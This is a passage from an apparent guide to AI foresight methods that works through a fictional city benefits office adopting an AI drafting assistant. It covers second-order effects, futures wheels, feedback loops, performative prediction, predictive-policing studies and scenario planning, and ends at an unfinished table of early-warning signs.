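The methods described so far mostly examine the assistant and the office using it. But tenants, landlords and advice workers, none of whom the office controls, will also change what they do once the assistant is running.

### What counts as second-order

A first-order effect follows from a system's operation without anyone changing their behaviour in between. A second-order effect arises when people, markets or institutions respond to a first-order effect, and a third-order effect when someone responds to a second-order one. If the assistant drafts decisions in a day, faster decisions are a first-order effect. If more people then apply because they no longer expect to wait months, the extra applications are a second-order effect. If the council lowers the weekly award to pay for them, the cut is a third-order effect.

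Applicants who learn to write for the model are a harder case. Suppose the assistant drafts an award more often when people write "my hours vary" than when they write "it depends on the week". That difference is a failure and a first-order effect, because it exists before anyone knows about it. If a tenants' advice centre then compares its clients' letters, spots the pattern and hands out a template, the phrases that applicants copy are a second-order effect. If the office responds by demanding extra proof from everyone with variable hours, that demand is a third-order effect.

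Whether an effect is first-order or second-order can depend on small details of the story. If the form itself tells applicants to write "my hours vary", their wording is a first-order effect, because the instructions are part of the system. If a newspaper article prompts people to write for the AI before launch, they are responding to the system they expect, before it has had any direct effect. It seems best to call this second-order too, since the result still depends on how people respond.

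The boundary matters because it determines which tests can detect an effect. Running the assistant on last year's applications can show the office the bias towards "my hours vary", but not the template, because the people who wrote those applications had never dealt with the assistant.

### Five mechanisms

The problem in the template story arises because applicants adapt to the assistant. An applicant who copies the phrase changes the draft but not her circumstances, which researchers call gaming. Another applicant might learn that the assistant looks for a full month of payslips and send them, an improvement the office should welcome. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) surveys research on both gaming and improvement.

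A system's outputs can also end up in its own training data. If the supplier retrains the assistant on last year's signed decisions, most of them will have begun as the assistant's drafts. Any error a caseworker missed becomes a training example of a correct decision.

People may lose skills they no longer practise. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those done without it afterwards. The study was observational, so the drop may have had another cause.

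Greater efficiency can also increase demand, an effect called rebound. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Suppose the assistant cuts a caseworker's time per application from 30 minutes to 24, so the office's 50,000 applications take 20,000 hours a year instead of 25,000. If faster decisions attract 12,500 more applications, the office saves no time overall. This needn't be a bad result, because many of the new applicants may have qualified all along.

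Changes in norms are the hardest second-order effects to spot in advance. For example, an AI assistant might write a letter that sets out a household's income and debts on one page. If landlords start asking prospective tenants for this letter, a tenant who would rather keep it private may look as if she has something to hide.

### The futures wheel

The futurist Jerome Glenn invented the futures wheel in 1971 as a way for a group to find second-order effects. In *The Futures Wheel*, Glenn (2021) explains that the group writes a change in the middle of a sheet of paper and its direct consequences in a ring around it. They then set the original change aside and ask what each consequence would lead to, which gives the second ring, and repeat the step for the third.

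Bengston (2015), in a guide also called *The Futures Wheel*, advises finishing each ring before starting the next, because a group that follows one chain outwards returns to linear thinking. The leader should accept a first-ring entry only if it follows from the change with no event in between. This test is slightly stricter than counting responses, since an intervening event might not be anybody's response. Groups of four to six work best, and they need people who think differently from one another.

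A small part of a wheel for the benefits assistant might look like this, with "The assistant drafts every decision" at the centre:

| First ring | Second ring | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions take days | Households that had never bothered to apply now do | The budget runs short, and the council tightens the rules |
| Decisions take days | Landlords accept more tenants who receive benefits | Fewer families need emergency housing |
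| Letters list income and debts | Landlords ask prospective tenants for the letter | Tenants who won't show it lose flats |
| Caseworkers check drafts and seldom write decisions | The office hires people who know the rules less well | The supplier doubles its price, and the city has to pay |
| Some phrases lead to awards more often | Advice centres hand out a template | The office demands documents that people paid in cash don't have |

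Glenn became dissatisfied with his original version because people tended to stay within their own fields. Economists, for example, listed economic effects. His second version requires a group to consider a fixed set of areas, such as politics, culture and the environment. The benefits office might choose housing, family life, public money and the law.

A wheel can contain contradictory consequences. One that a consultant made for the US National Security Agency listed both "more control" and "less control" as consequences of the agency's growing dependence on software. Glenn thinks such contradictions can be useful because they show where the outcome depends on how managers react. In the benefits office, caseworkers could have more or less time for difficult claims, depending on whether the city keeps their posts.

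After finishing the wheel, some groups score each entry for likelihood and desirability. Bengston suggests using the scores to find, among other things, consequences that are likely and very undesirable, unlikely but very desirable, or scored differently by people with different points of view. Landlords and tenants, for example, would probably score the letter differently.

A futures wheel doesn't show that any of its entries are true. Glenn warns that people may mistake a correlation for a cause, lose track of timing, or assume that the possible consequences will happen.

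### Drawing the loops

Some chains of effects return to where they started. In Glenn's example, more highways bring more drivers, more congestion and then more highways. A causal loop diagram shows these loops with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two things it connects rise and fall together, and a minus sign means that one falls when the other rises. According to *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing and compounds a change, while a loop with an odd number is balancing and counteracts it.

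The benefits office has at least one of each:

- Faster decisions → (+) more applications → (+) a longer queue → (−) faster decisions. One minus sign makes this a balancing loop, which eats away at the time saved.
- A longer queue → (−) time for each check → (−) mistakes that get through → (+) appeals → (+) a longer queue. Two minus signs make this a reinforcing loop.

Appeals also arrive months after the decisions, so the manager would see the queue shrink first and might cut staff just before the appeals came in. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) includes a similar diagram for lending, where a repayment takes time to improve a borrower's credit score. In that system, once the balancing loop affects some groups, the reinforcing loop can turn from virtuous to vicious and make it even harder for them to build credit.

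*Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) proposes drawing the diagrams with the people a system will affect. It also describes a more exact tool, the stock and flow diagram, whose makers must define what accumulates and how fast. For the office, one stock would be the appeals awaiting a hearing, and its flows would be the number of appeals arriving and leaving each week.

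The plus and minus signs in a diagram don't show how strong a loop is. The diagram would look the same whether a reinforcing loop added a few appeals and then leveled off or produced more appeals than the office could handle.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

The strength of a feedback loop is easiest to study when people act on a model's predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

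Suppose the supplier adds a feature to the benefits assistant that estimates how often self-employed applicants leave out some of their income. Call the estimate θ. The higher it is, the harder caseworkers search, and the more undeclared income they record. The recorded rate is then

recorded rate = a + bθ

Let a be the rate caseworkers would record without any prediction, and b the strength of the feedback. Suppose a is 0.10 and b is 0.5. The first model learns from records made before the feature existed, so its estimate is 0.10. Caseworkers act on that estimate and record a rate of 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. The supplier retrains the model on the new records, and the estimate becomes 0.15. Further rounds give 0.175, then 0.1875, with each increase half the size of the one before. The estimate approaches a/(1 − b), which is 0.20.

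The result depends heavily on b:

| b | First four estimates | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.075, 0.0625 | Swings back and forth, settling near 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875 | Settles at 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | Rises by 0.10 every time |
| 1.5 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.475, 0.8125 | Rises faster and faster |

When b reaches 1, no stable point exists, and after nine retrainings the model would estimate that every self-employed applicant hides income. The formula would break down before then, since caseworkers can't record a rate above 100 percent, but the office would already have treated thousands of people as suspects. A negative b describes Merton's self-defeating prediction, for example if applicants hear about the searches and declare more income.

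Ordinary monitoring would miss the problem when b is 0.5. At the stable point, the model predicts 20 percent and caseworkers record 20 percent, so the model looks perfectly accurate, although half of that figure exists only because of the model. The formula also doesn't show whether the extra cases are real. Caseworkers might be finding income that they used to overlook, in which case they are probably still overlooking it among employees. Or they might be counting innocent payments from relatives.

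*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that two retrainings are enough to measure b in this simple case. The office divides the second change in the estimate by the first: (0.175 − 0.15)/(0.15 − 0.10) = 0.5. It can then calculate a and the stable point without waiting for the model to reach it. The method fails if something else changes in the meantime, such as the rule on what counts as income.

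Hardt also shows how to stop runaway estimates. During training, the developer adds a penalty of size δ on large estimates, which divides each new estimate by 1 + δ. The estimate then settles over repeated retraining as long as b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With b at 1 and δ at 0.5, it settles at 0.20. But the caseworkers would then record 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, so the stable estimate is ten percentage points too low, and someone has to remember to correct for the penalty.

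Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general version for models with many parameters. Retraining converges if small changes to a model cause only small changes in the data, and if the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, retraining may never converge.

"Performative Prediction" also distinguishes a stable model from the best one. In its example, a model predicts whether a biased coin will land heads, and the prediction shifts the coin's bias. With suitable numbers, the stable model predicts a 75 percent chance of heads for one kind of coin, which matches the true chance. The model with the lowest squared error predicts 83 percent for that kind of coin, while the true chance is 77 percent. Its average error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated prediction makes the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Similarly, a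 bank that cared only about predicting defaults accurately would have a reason to push some borrowers towards default.

Some researchers also fear that language models will degrade as they are retrained on more and more machine-written text, including their own. Hardt's analysis supports earlier findings that a supply of real data can keep retraining stable. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) reports a proof that retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough. If the benefits office drafts 5,000 applications a year by hand to preserve its staff's skills, it will also have some decisions that the assistant didn't influence.

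### Patrols that confirm themselves

Predictive policing is the best-studied case of such feedback. Software from PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, uses past crime records to pick small areas for police to patrol. Crimes that officers discover there can be added to the records used for later predictions. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this with drug crime in Oakland and found that the software repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods.

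Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain why with an urn. Imagine one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. The urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, which represent the crime records so far. Each day goes as follows:

1. The officer draws a ball, and its colour decides which neighbourhood to patrol.
2. The officer puts the ball back.
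3. If the patrol discovers a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of black balls settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and early luck. The officer never learns that the rates are equal, because nobody collects evidence from the neighbourhood the officer doesn't visit.

If patrols discover a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, and the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for each, B's expected share of new balls is initially about 52.4 percent. When B holds 60 percent of the balls, its expected share of new ones is 62.3 percent, because patrols visit B more often and discover slightly more crime per visit there. B's expected share of new balls always exceeds its current share, so in the long run almost every patrol goes to B, although a fair allocation would send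 it only 52.4 percent of them.

Reported crimes weaken this effect because residents can call the police from either neighbourhood. If reports and discoveries count equally and both match the true crime rates, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives B a long-run share of 53.6 percent, which is close to correct. The error grows as the difference between the crime rates increases, but shrinks again if nearly all the crime is in one neighbourhood. Residents who distrust the police may also report fewer crimes.

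Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. If 90 percent of patrols go to neighbourhood A and 10 percent to B, the police delete 90 percent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 percent of those in B. If crime rates are equal, each neighbourhood then contributes the same number of records, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In an urn model of two Oakland neighbourhoods, every patrol went to the one with more crime without the correction, while about 56.7 percent, the correct share, went there with it. The filter also worked in a simulation of PredPol without any change to the software, though the results remained noisy.

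The correction discards 82 percent of the discovered crimes in the 90–10 example. Ensign and colleagues point out that weighting each record instead would do the same job. If the benefits office searches 90 percent of self-employed applicants' files and 10 percent of employees' files, it can count each omission it finds among employees nine times. Neither method helps if officers or caseworkers record more offences among some people than among others who behave the same way.

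### Evidence from real patrols

Later simulations have also produced this feedback loop. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues found that predictive policing algorithms create biased feedback even from completely random data. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated Baltimore and found that patrols were less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day. But these results depend on how the researchers assumed police would act.

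Field evidence is more mixed. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Officers received patrol maps from an algorithm on some days and from a human analyst on others. The proportions of arrests by ethnic group did not differ significantly. Arrests and crime both roughly doubled inside the algorithm's target areas, and the number of arrests per crime was similar or lower.

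One likely reason is that the algorithm learned from burglaries and car thefts, which victims mostly report themselves, and not from arrests. The trial also wasn't suited to detecting a slow loop, because both kinds of day took place in the same divisions and any gradual build-up in the records would have affected both. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) adds that the analysis counted arrests of every kind, including many unrelated to the crimes the algorithm predicted. In one division, more than 41 percent were for minor offences such as loitering or drug possession. Isaac also points out that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. Both sides had a stake in the result, since Brantingham and Mohler helped to found PredPol and Isaac had co-written the Oakland simulation.

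*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) found that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. A large American police force had changed the list of crimes that PredPol used, which moved its target areas. Jabri compared the areas that police received as targets with similar ones that the software had picked but no longer sent them. Police presence reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas. Recorded traffic incidents seem to have risen, probably because officers find most of these themselves. In the formula, b is negative for burglary and probably positive for traffic offences. The patrols also widened the gap in arrests between Black and white people.

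A feedback loop can start only if police act on the predictions. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, all for places that police had not patrolled. Fewer than 100 matched a later reported crime of the predicted type. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that in Haverhill, Massachusetts, the software recommended patrols in neighbourhoods with three times the Latino population and twice the low-income population of other neighbourhoods. This disparity is evidence of unequal attention but not of a feedback loop, because the first year's records could have been just as skewed.

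A feedback loop can also form through officers' memories. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) records a workshop at which the law professor Elizabeth Joh described an officer who focuses on an area because the software has often flagged it before, even if it hasn't flagged it that day. Filtering the data wouldn't prevent this. Similarly, caseworkers might keep suspecting self-employed applicants after the office removes the estimate from their screens.

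### Simulated tenants

An urn model has only one officer, whereas agent-based models contain many simulated people who follow rules and react to one another, so they can represent a template that spreads from neighbour to neighbour. *FairSense* (2025) simulates a machine-learning system together with a model of its surroundings to look for unfairness that develops over time, and one of its cases is predictive policing.

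The benefits office could simulate 1,000 applicants, each with some chance of hearing about the template from a neighbour and of using it. If the template reaches 5 percent of applicants under one plausible assumption and 80 percent under another, the office can't treat the simulation as a prediction, but it can use the result to decide which assumption to check, perhaps by asking the advice centre how quickly its last template spread.

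Researchers can give a language model a description of a person and ask what that person would do, instead of writing the rules by hand. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulated versions of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched the participants' answers to a large social survey 85 percent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

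Tests from 2025 were less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with their simulated "digital twins" in 19 preregistered studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's. This reduced variation is a particular problem for foresight, because a response like the template may begin with a few unusual people.

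Yuan Gao and colleagues tested whether language models reproduce people's strategic behaviour, which matters more for predicting how people will game a system. In their game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets a bonus of 20, so each player benefits from guessing the other's request. Almost none of the models reproduced the pattern of people's choices. Newer models may do better, but the office shouldn't assume that simulated tenants will exploit a loophole the way real ones would.

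These studies mostly compared single answers or choices. A simulation of a society has to predict thousands of successive reactions correctly, and small errors can accumulate. The office could test its simulation on a past event, such as the year it moved the application form online, by checking whether the simulated tenants respond as the real ones did. It would need to keep any account of that year out of the model's instructions.

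Publishing a simulation can make the outcome it predicts more likely. Pérez-Ortiz (2024) warns in *From Prediction to Foresight* that forecasts may do this by influencing decision-makers, markets or the public. For example, if the city announces that a certain phrase could fool the assistant, it gives people a template for doing so.

### When to stop

Sceptics can object that anyone can extend a chain of effects indefinitely and make it end wherever they like. A critic could argue that an AI assistant that speeds up payments will lead landlords to raise rents, which will drive young families away until a school closes. An enthusiast could start from the same faster payments and end with a thriving neighbourhood.

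Each further order of consequences adds more possibilities to consider and makes each one less certain. Bengston reports a futures wheel on ageing forests with 5 first-order, 26 second-order and 122 third-order consequences. At that rate, there would be almost 600 fourth-order consequences. If each of three links has a 60 percent chance of following from the last, the whole chain has a 22 percent chance. If each link's chance could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent, the chain's could be anywhere from 6 to 51 percent.

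A group therefore needs rules for when to stop. Bengston usually stops at the third ring, because consequences beyond it become too tenuous. Glenn describes a "rule of unanimity", which allows an entry on the wheel only if everyone finds it plausible. This would exclude the school closure, but it could also exclude the template if only the tenant adviser had ever seen one. Bengston prefers to include even unlikely consequences and sort them later.

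Asking for evidence seems better than asking for agreement. Each link should rest on something people could check, such as a similar case, a record or a conversation with the people who would respond. The adviser could show the group a template for another benefit. Probably nobody in the room knows whether faster payments raise rents, so the group can't follow the chain past that first link to the school until someone finds out.

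The office should next consider the size of each effect. Landlords might ask thousands of tenants for the assistant's letter, while a template that changes a few dozen awards may not justify another afternoon's work. Reversibility can override both rules. The office can withdraw a bad form in a week, but it can't easily restore a family's lost home or replace twenty years of caseworkers' experience. It should therefore examine any chain of effects that could lead to either loss, even when one link is weak.

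The last rule is to ask whether anyone could act on the finding. The office could take the debts out of the letter before launch, which would deal with most of the landlord problem without anyone estimating how likely it is. The office can't stop the council from tightening the rules if applications rise, but the council can plan for that, so the office should pass on the warning. If neither the office nor anyone it could tell would act differently, the group can leave the rest of that chain blank.

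## Scenarios

A futures wheel starts from the assistant and follows its effects outwards. But conditions at the benefits office will also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. A recession could double the number of applicants, or a court could rule that signing an AI's draft doesn't count as making a decision. Scenarios help a team prepare for changes like these, which it can't control and often can't predict.

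A scenario describes one way the future could go, and a team uses it to test a plan. *On human-centred security* (2024) quotes a common definition, which adds that the description should be plausible and rest on consistent assumptions about "key driving forces". A scenario for the office might describe the year after the city's largest employer closes, so that staff can work out whether they would cope. A forecast, by contrast, is a prediction that someone can score later, such as "Applications will rise by 10 to 20 percent next year". A threat model sets out who might attack a system and how, such as a landlord who uploads forged tenancy agreements. A test case is an input with a known right answer, such as a payslip for a weekly wage.

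Researchers often use the word "scenario" in other senses. In *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues screened 555 records from the past decade and rejected 183 at the first reading because they weren't about imagining the future. Many of these used "scenario" for a set of test conditions, such as those a self-driving car might meet. Of the 59 papers they eventually kept, 22 used scenarios mainly to find out what people need and value, and only 10 used them mainly to anticipate threats.

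### Four futures for the benefits office

The procedure that most handbooks teach owes much to Peter Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View* (1991). In outline, a team does the following:

1. Choose the decision that the scenarios should inform.
2. List the driving forces that could affect how it turns out.
3. Pick two forces that are both important and uncertain.
4. Combine two versions of each force to get four futures, and write a short story about each.
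5. Test the plan in all four.
6. Name early signs that would show which future is arriving.

Suppose the city has to decide whether to sign a five-year contract for the assistant. The assistant should save a fifth of caseworkers' time, so the city also plans to cut their hours from 25,000 a year to 20,000.

The team lists rents, local jobs, the supplier's prices, staff turnover, benefit rates and court rulings. Benefit rates matter, but everyone knows they will change each April, so that change belongs in all four futures. The team picks the number of applications, which could stay at 50,000 or double, and the law. Courts might accept a signed draft, or they might require caseworkers to reach their own decision before seeing it. The team assumes that this would take 36 minutes per application, the usual 30 to decide and 6 to compare the decision with the draft. The office would then need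 these hours a year:

| | Courts accept a signed draft | Courts require an independent decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 applications | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 applications | 40,000 | 60,000 |

The plan works in only one of the four futures. If the courts require independent decisions (the right-hand column), the assistant adds work, since the office would need only 25,000 or 50,000 hours without it. The city should therefore ask for the right to leave the contract after such a ruling. If applications double, the city will need a different remedy, perhaps an agreement to borrow trained staff from a neighbouring city. Delaying the staff cuts for two years would help in three of the futures and waste 5,000 hours a year in the fourth.

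The stories can reveal problems that the hours don't. A story for the bottom right-hand corner might read: "It is February, and the queue is five months long. Caseworkers are supposed to decide before opening the draft, but a supervisor tells them to open it first." The office could then ask the supplier to record when each caseworker opens a draft.

A grid like this works only if the two forces can vary separately. If the team had chosen local unemployment and the number of applications, two of the corners would have been hard to fill, because those forces mostly rise together. Four futures also leave out a lot, such as the supplier going bankrupt, which neither force covers.

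One way to find driving forces is to ask people who work in different places. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* describes two workshops in which 19 practitioners named emerging developments, discussed their causes and checked them against their own experience. One example was a navigation app in Taiwan that inferred the timing of traffic lights from vehicle movements, although the government had never released the timing data. The analysts kept developments that came up in both workshops and at several kinds of institution. This filters out one person's pet concern, but it could also discard an early sign that only one person has noticed.

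### Delphi, backcasting, changing values and rehearsals

Delphi, the anonymous polling of experts over several rounds, can produce either scenarios or a forecast. As Floridi and Strait describe it, the experts are not allowed to talk to each other. After each round, a facilitator looks for points of agreement and asks further questions, until the list of likely outcomes is short. Suppose the benefits office asks ten economists, lawyers and tenant advisers how many applications it will receive in five years' time. If their final answers are all close to 60,000, the office has a forecast. If six answer about 50,000 and four about 100,000 because they disagree about whether a car plant will close, the office can use the plant's closure as one axis of a scenario grid. Pushing the experts towards a consensus would hide this disagreement, which is the most useful result.

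Floridi and Strait point out that companies may avoid Delphi because the experts would learn about unreleased products. They also warn that the exercise can turn into groupthink if some experts understand the technology very differently from others.

In backcasting, a team describes a future it wants and works back to the present. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the method in 1982 in work on energy policy. The office might want every tenant, five years from now, to be able to question a decision with a caseworker who could have made it without the assistant. For that, caseworkers must still be drafting some decisions by hand in year four, which requires a training budget in year two. The city has to set that money aside before it spends the savings from the assistant. The four futures would not have produced this list of steps, because they describe what might happen to the office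 rather than what it hopes to achieve.

Techno-moral scenarios allow for changes in values. Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding proposed them in 2010, using medical experiments on people as their example. The writer first describes current moral views and practices, then introduces the technology and works out what people would argue about, and finally judges how they might settle it. That settlement becomes the starting point for another round. For example, a tenant today might be insulted to learn that a machine drafted the refusal she received, but in fifteen years tenants might think a caseworker who decides without a machine is careless.

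Floridi and Strait report that Boenink and her colleagues distinguish three levels of moral change. Abstract principles change very slowly, the rules and practices of institutions change faster, and people renegotiate local questions constantly. Floridi and Strait think foresight is more reliable for local questions because they involve fewer unknowns. The office could probably guess whether its own caseworkers will start telling tenants "the system suggested it", but not what the country will think fairness requires in 2045. Techno-moral scenarios are also open to abuse, since a supplier can answer any objection by predicting that people will stop objecting.

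In a tabletop exercise, people rehearse an incident by playing their own roles while a facilitator feeds them events. For example, at nine o'clock the supplier emails that an update has been misreading dates for ten working days, which at 200 applications a day affects about 2,000 drafts. At half past nine, a journalist calls. The office may discover that nobody knows who is allowed to switch the assistant off, or how to find the letters that have already gone out. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a four-hour exercise on an AI security incident with more than 50 experts from government and industry. It used the lessons from this and a second exercise in a guide to sharing information about such incidents.

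### Stories about generative AI

Experts write most scenarios for planners, but researchers in Amsterdam and at Northwestern University have collected more than 300 from other people. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked people in the European Union to write a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead, in which generative AI harms the news. They analysed 119 stories by news consumers, content creators and technology developers.

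The researchers found 50 kinds of impact in the stories and sorted them into ten themes. Nearly every story described a decline in the quality of news, and many involved misinformation or lost jobs. News consumers wrote most about harm to people's well-being and about not knowing what to trust. Content creators focused more on the quality of journalism, and security came up mainly among developers. However, participants had to choose a main character from their own group. This probably explains part of the difference, since a story about someone reading the news is likely to be about whether to believe it.

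In *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), 106 Americans wrote stories about the effects of AI and were free to make them good or bad. Forty-seven stories included a benefit to an individual and 40 a harm to an individual. Twenty-six described harm to society, but only five a benefit. White participants described harms more often than others (59 percent against 44 percent). That was the only significant link with participants' backgrounds, and the sample was too small to support a firm conclusion about it.

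The most recent of these studies is closest to the work of the benefits office. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It*, collected 100 stories about generative AI in legal disputes, 25 from each of four groups. They counted how many broad categories of use, risk and benefit appeared in each story and added up the results:

| Group | Uses | Risks | Benefits |
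|---|---|---|---|
| EU legal professionals | 41 | 30 | 23 |
| EU citizens | 30 | 23 | 14 |
| US legal professionals | 53 | 21 | 25 |
| US citizens | 36 | 27 | 27 |

Legal professionals in the EU mentioned the most risks and those in the US the fewest, so an assessment's result could depend heavily on which lawyers take part. Six professionals in each region wrote about AI managing cases, for instance by assigning them to staff, but no citizens did. Citizens, especially those in the EU, worried more often about losing human contact. Because each group wrote so few stories, Kieslich and colleagues treat these differences only as trends.

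In one story by an American legal professional, software translates and summarises an asylum seeker's statement and makes her situation sound less serious than it is. A paralegal trusts the summary, and the client loses her case. The benefits assistant could also understate the danger described in a tenant's letter about a violent partner, and a caseworker who read only the draft wouldn't know.

The researchers wanted stories based on people's own experience, and language models made these harder to get. In the legal study, 19 people withdrew their stories after a detector flagged the text as probably AI-written and the researchers asked them about it.

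### Trying out a law on a story

Language models can also help when people use them openly. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write stories about the impacts from the news study, then rewrite each one as if Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires disclosure of some AI-generated content, were in force. 234 Americans rated 117 pairs of these stories. Average severity was 3.66 out of 5 without the law and 0.38 points lower with it. The drop was significant for harms to jobs, well-being and politics, among others, but not for harms to education, security or social cohesion.

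These ratings depend on how well GPT-4 made the law work in the story. In one pair of stories, an AI news generator invents a scandal and a candidate drops out of the race. In the rewritten version, the article carries a label and readers all pay attention to the fact-checkers. Anyone would rate the second version as less severe, but the rating is not evidence that real readers would notice a label.

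GPT-4's stories also covered a narrow range of harms. When Barnett and colleagues asked it for ten stories about well-being without naming a particular harm, nine were about mental harm and none about physical harm. It did much better when given the list of 50 impacts taken from people's stories, but still produced usable stories for only 39 of them, and discrimination was one of the impacts it failed on. An office that asked a model for twenty scenarios might get variations on the same two or three.

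Two later studies start from the actions the public wants. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), non-experts read the stories and proposed actions for organisations such as publishers or schools. A second survey ranked the proposals, and language models condensed the results into one-page fact sheets for policymakers.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, then searched for good combinations of these proposals. For political manipulation alone there were 31, which gives more than two billion possible combinations. The search began with random combinations, mixed the better ones together, made small random changes and repeated the process. Each combination received a score:

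score = α × reduction in perceived harm − β × cost + γ × public support

A policymaker chooses the weights α, β and γ. The researchers judged the costs themselves, took data on public support from earlier surveys, and used a language model to rewrite the stories and rate the harm before and after.

When the search considered only harm, it selected 11 proposals on average, and severity fell by 1.76 points. When it weighted harm and cost equally, it selected three, and severity fell by 1.67 points. The eight extra proposals lowered severity by less than another tenth of a point. When the search ignored cost, two thirds of the runs included a proposal that at least one of the researchers had judged impossible. One was for social media companies to label every AI-generated post, which no existing technology can do reliably. This kind of difficulty doesn't come up in the stories from 2024, in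 which labels appear and readers heed them.

The scores still only predict people's opinions. People who rated the original stories hardly agreed (0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The model followed the average opinion fairly well on 18 test stories that had many more raters, with a correlation of 0.79 for severity. But the average opinion about a fictional harm may differ greatly from a law's real effect. Barnett and colleagues present the method as a way to decide which policies to evaluate properly, and they haven't yet tried it with policymakers.

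### Why a detailed story seems likely

Suppose a city council member describes a scenario in which the car plant closes, applications double, caseworkers stop checking drafts properly, a wrongly refused family wins in court, and the city switches the assistant off. If each of the five steps has a 70 percent chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. It probably sounds more likely than that, because each event explains the next.

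Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone, but people often judge that they are. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy in 1983. In 1982 they asked professional forecasters at a conference to estimate probabilities for the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, although every future that fits the second description also fits the first.

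The 17 percent is the probability of the whole story, not of its ending alone. The city could also switch the assistant off because of a price rise or a data leak, so the total chance of a shutdown could be well above 17 percent. Dismissing the ending because the story is improbable is also a mistake.

Defenders of scenarios reply that scenarios are meant to cover the important possibilities, and that their odds don't matter. The four futures are useful if together they put the plan under every important kind of strain. If an exit clause costs little, the contract needs one whether the chance of a court ruling is 10 percent or 40 percent. This is a good reply as long as people use the scenarios for coverage.

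Readers tend to treat a single scenario as a forecast because it can't cover a range of outcomes. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story with two endings about the arrival of superhuman AI. They said that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later, but the year in the title was easier to remember. People also make this mistake when they set budgets, because they have to decide how much each future matters and may go by which story was the most gripping. This is a version of the slide from "if" to "then" that Nordmann criticised.

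People who write several scenarios can still overestimate how likely they are. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 percent. The most open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were affected most because they could see how each scenario might come true.

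As with a premortem, the benefits office should estimate the probabilities on a later day. It could work from one-line descriptions of the four futures, without the stories. If it counts anything above 75,000 applications as "doubled", the four futures cover every case, so their probabilities must add up to 100 percent. If the team's first guesses are 40, 35, 30 and 25 percent, they add up to 130, and the team should revise them.

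### Early-warning signs

Scenarios make a difference only once someone decides what to do if one starts to come true. Early-warning signs can then show when to act. Cremer and Whittlestone, who call such signs canaries, advise asking machine-learning researchers what their current methods can't do, and treating the overcoming of each limitation as a milestone. They advise against asking when AI will match people at every task, because that is outside the researchers' expertise.

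The office could put the same kind of question to a housing lawyer. Asked when a court will rule on AI-drafted refusals, the lawyer can only guess. Asked what is stopping such a case now, she might say that no legal charity has agreed to fund one. The funding of a case is then a sign that the office can watch for:

| Sign | What it warns of | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
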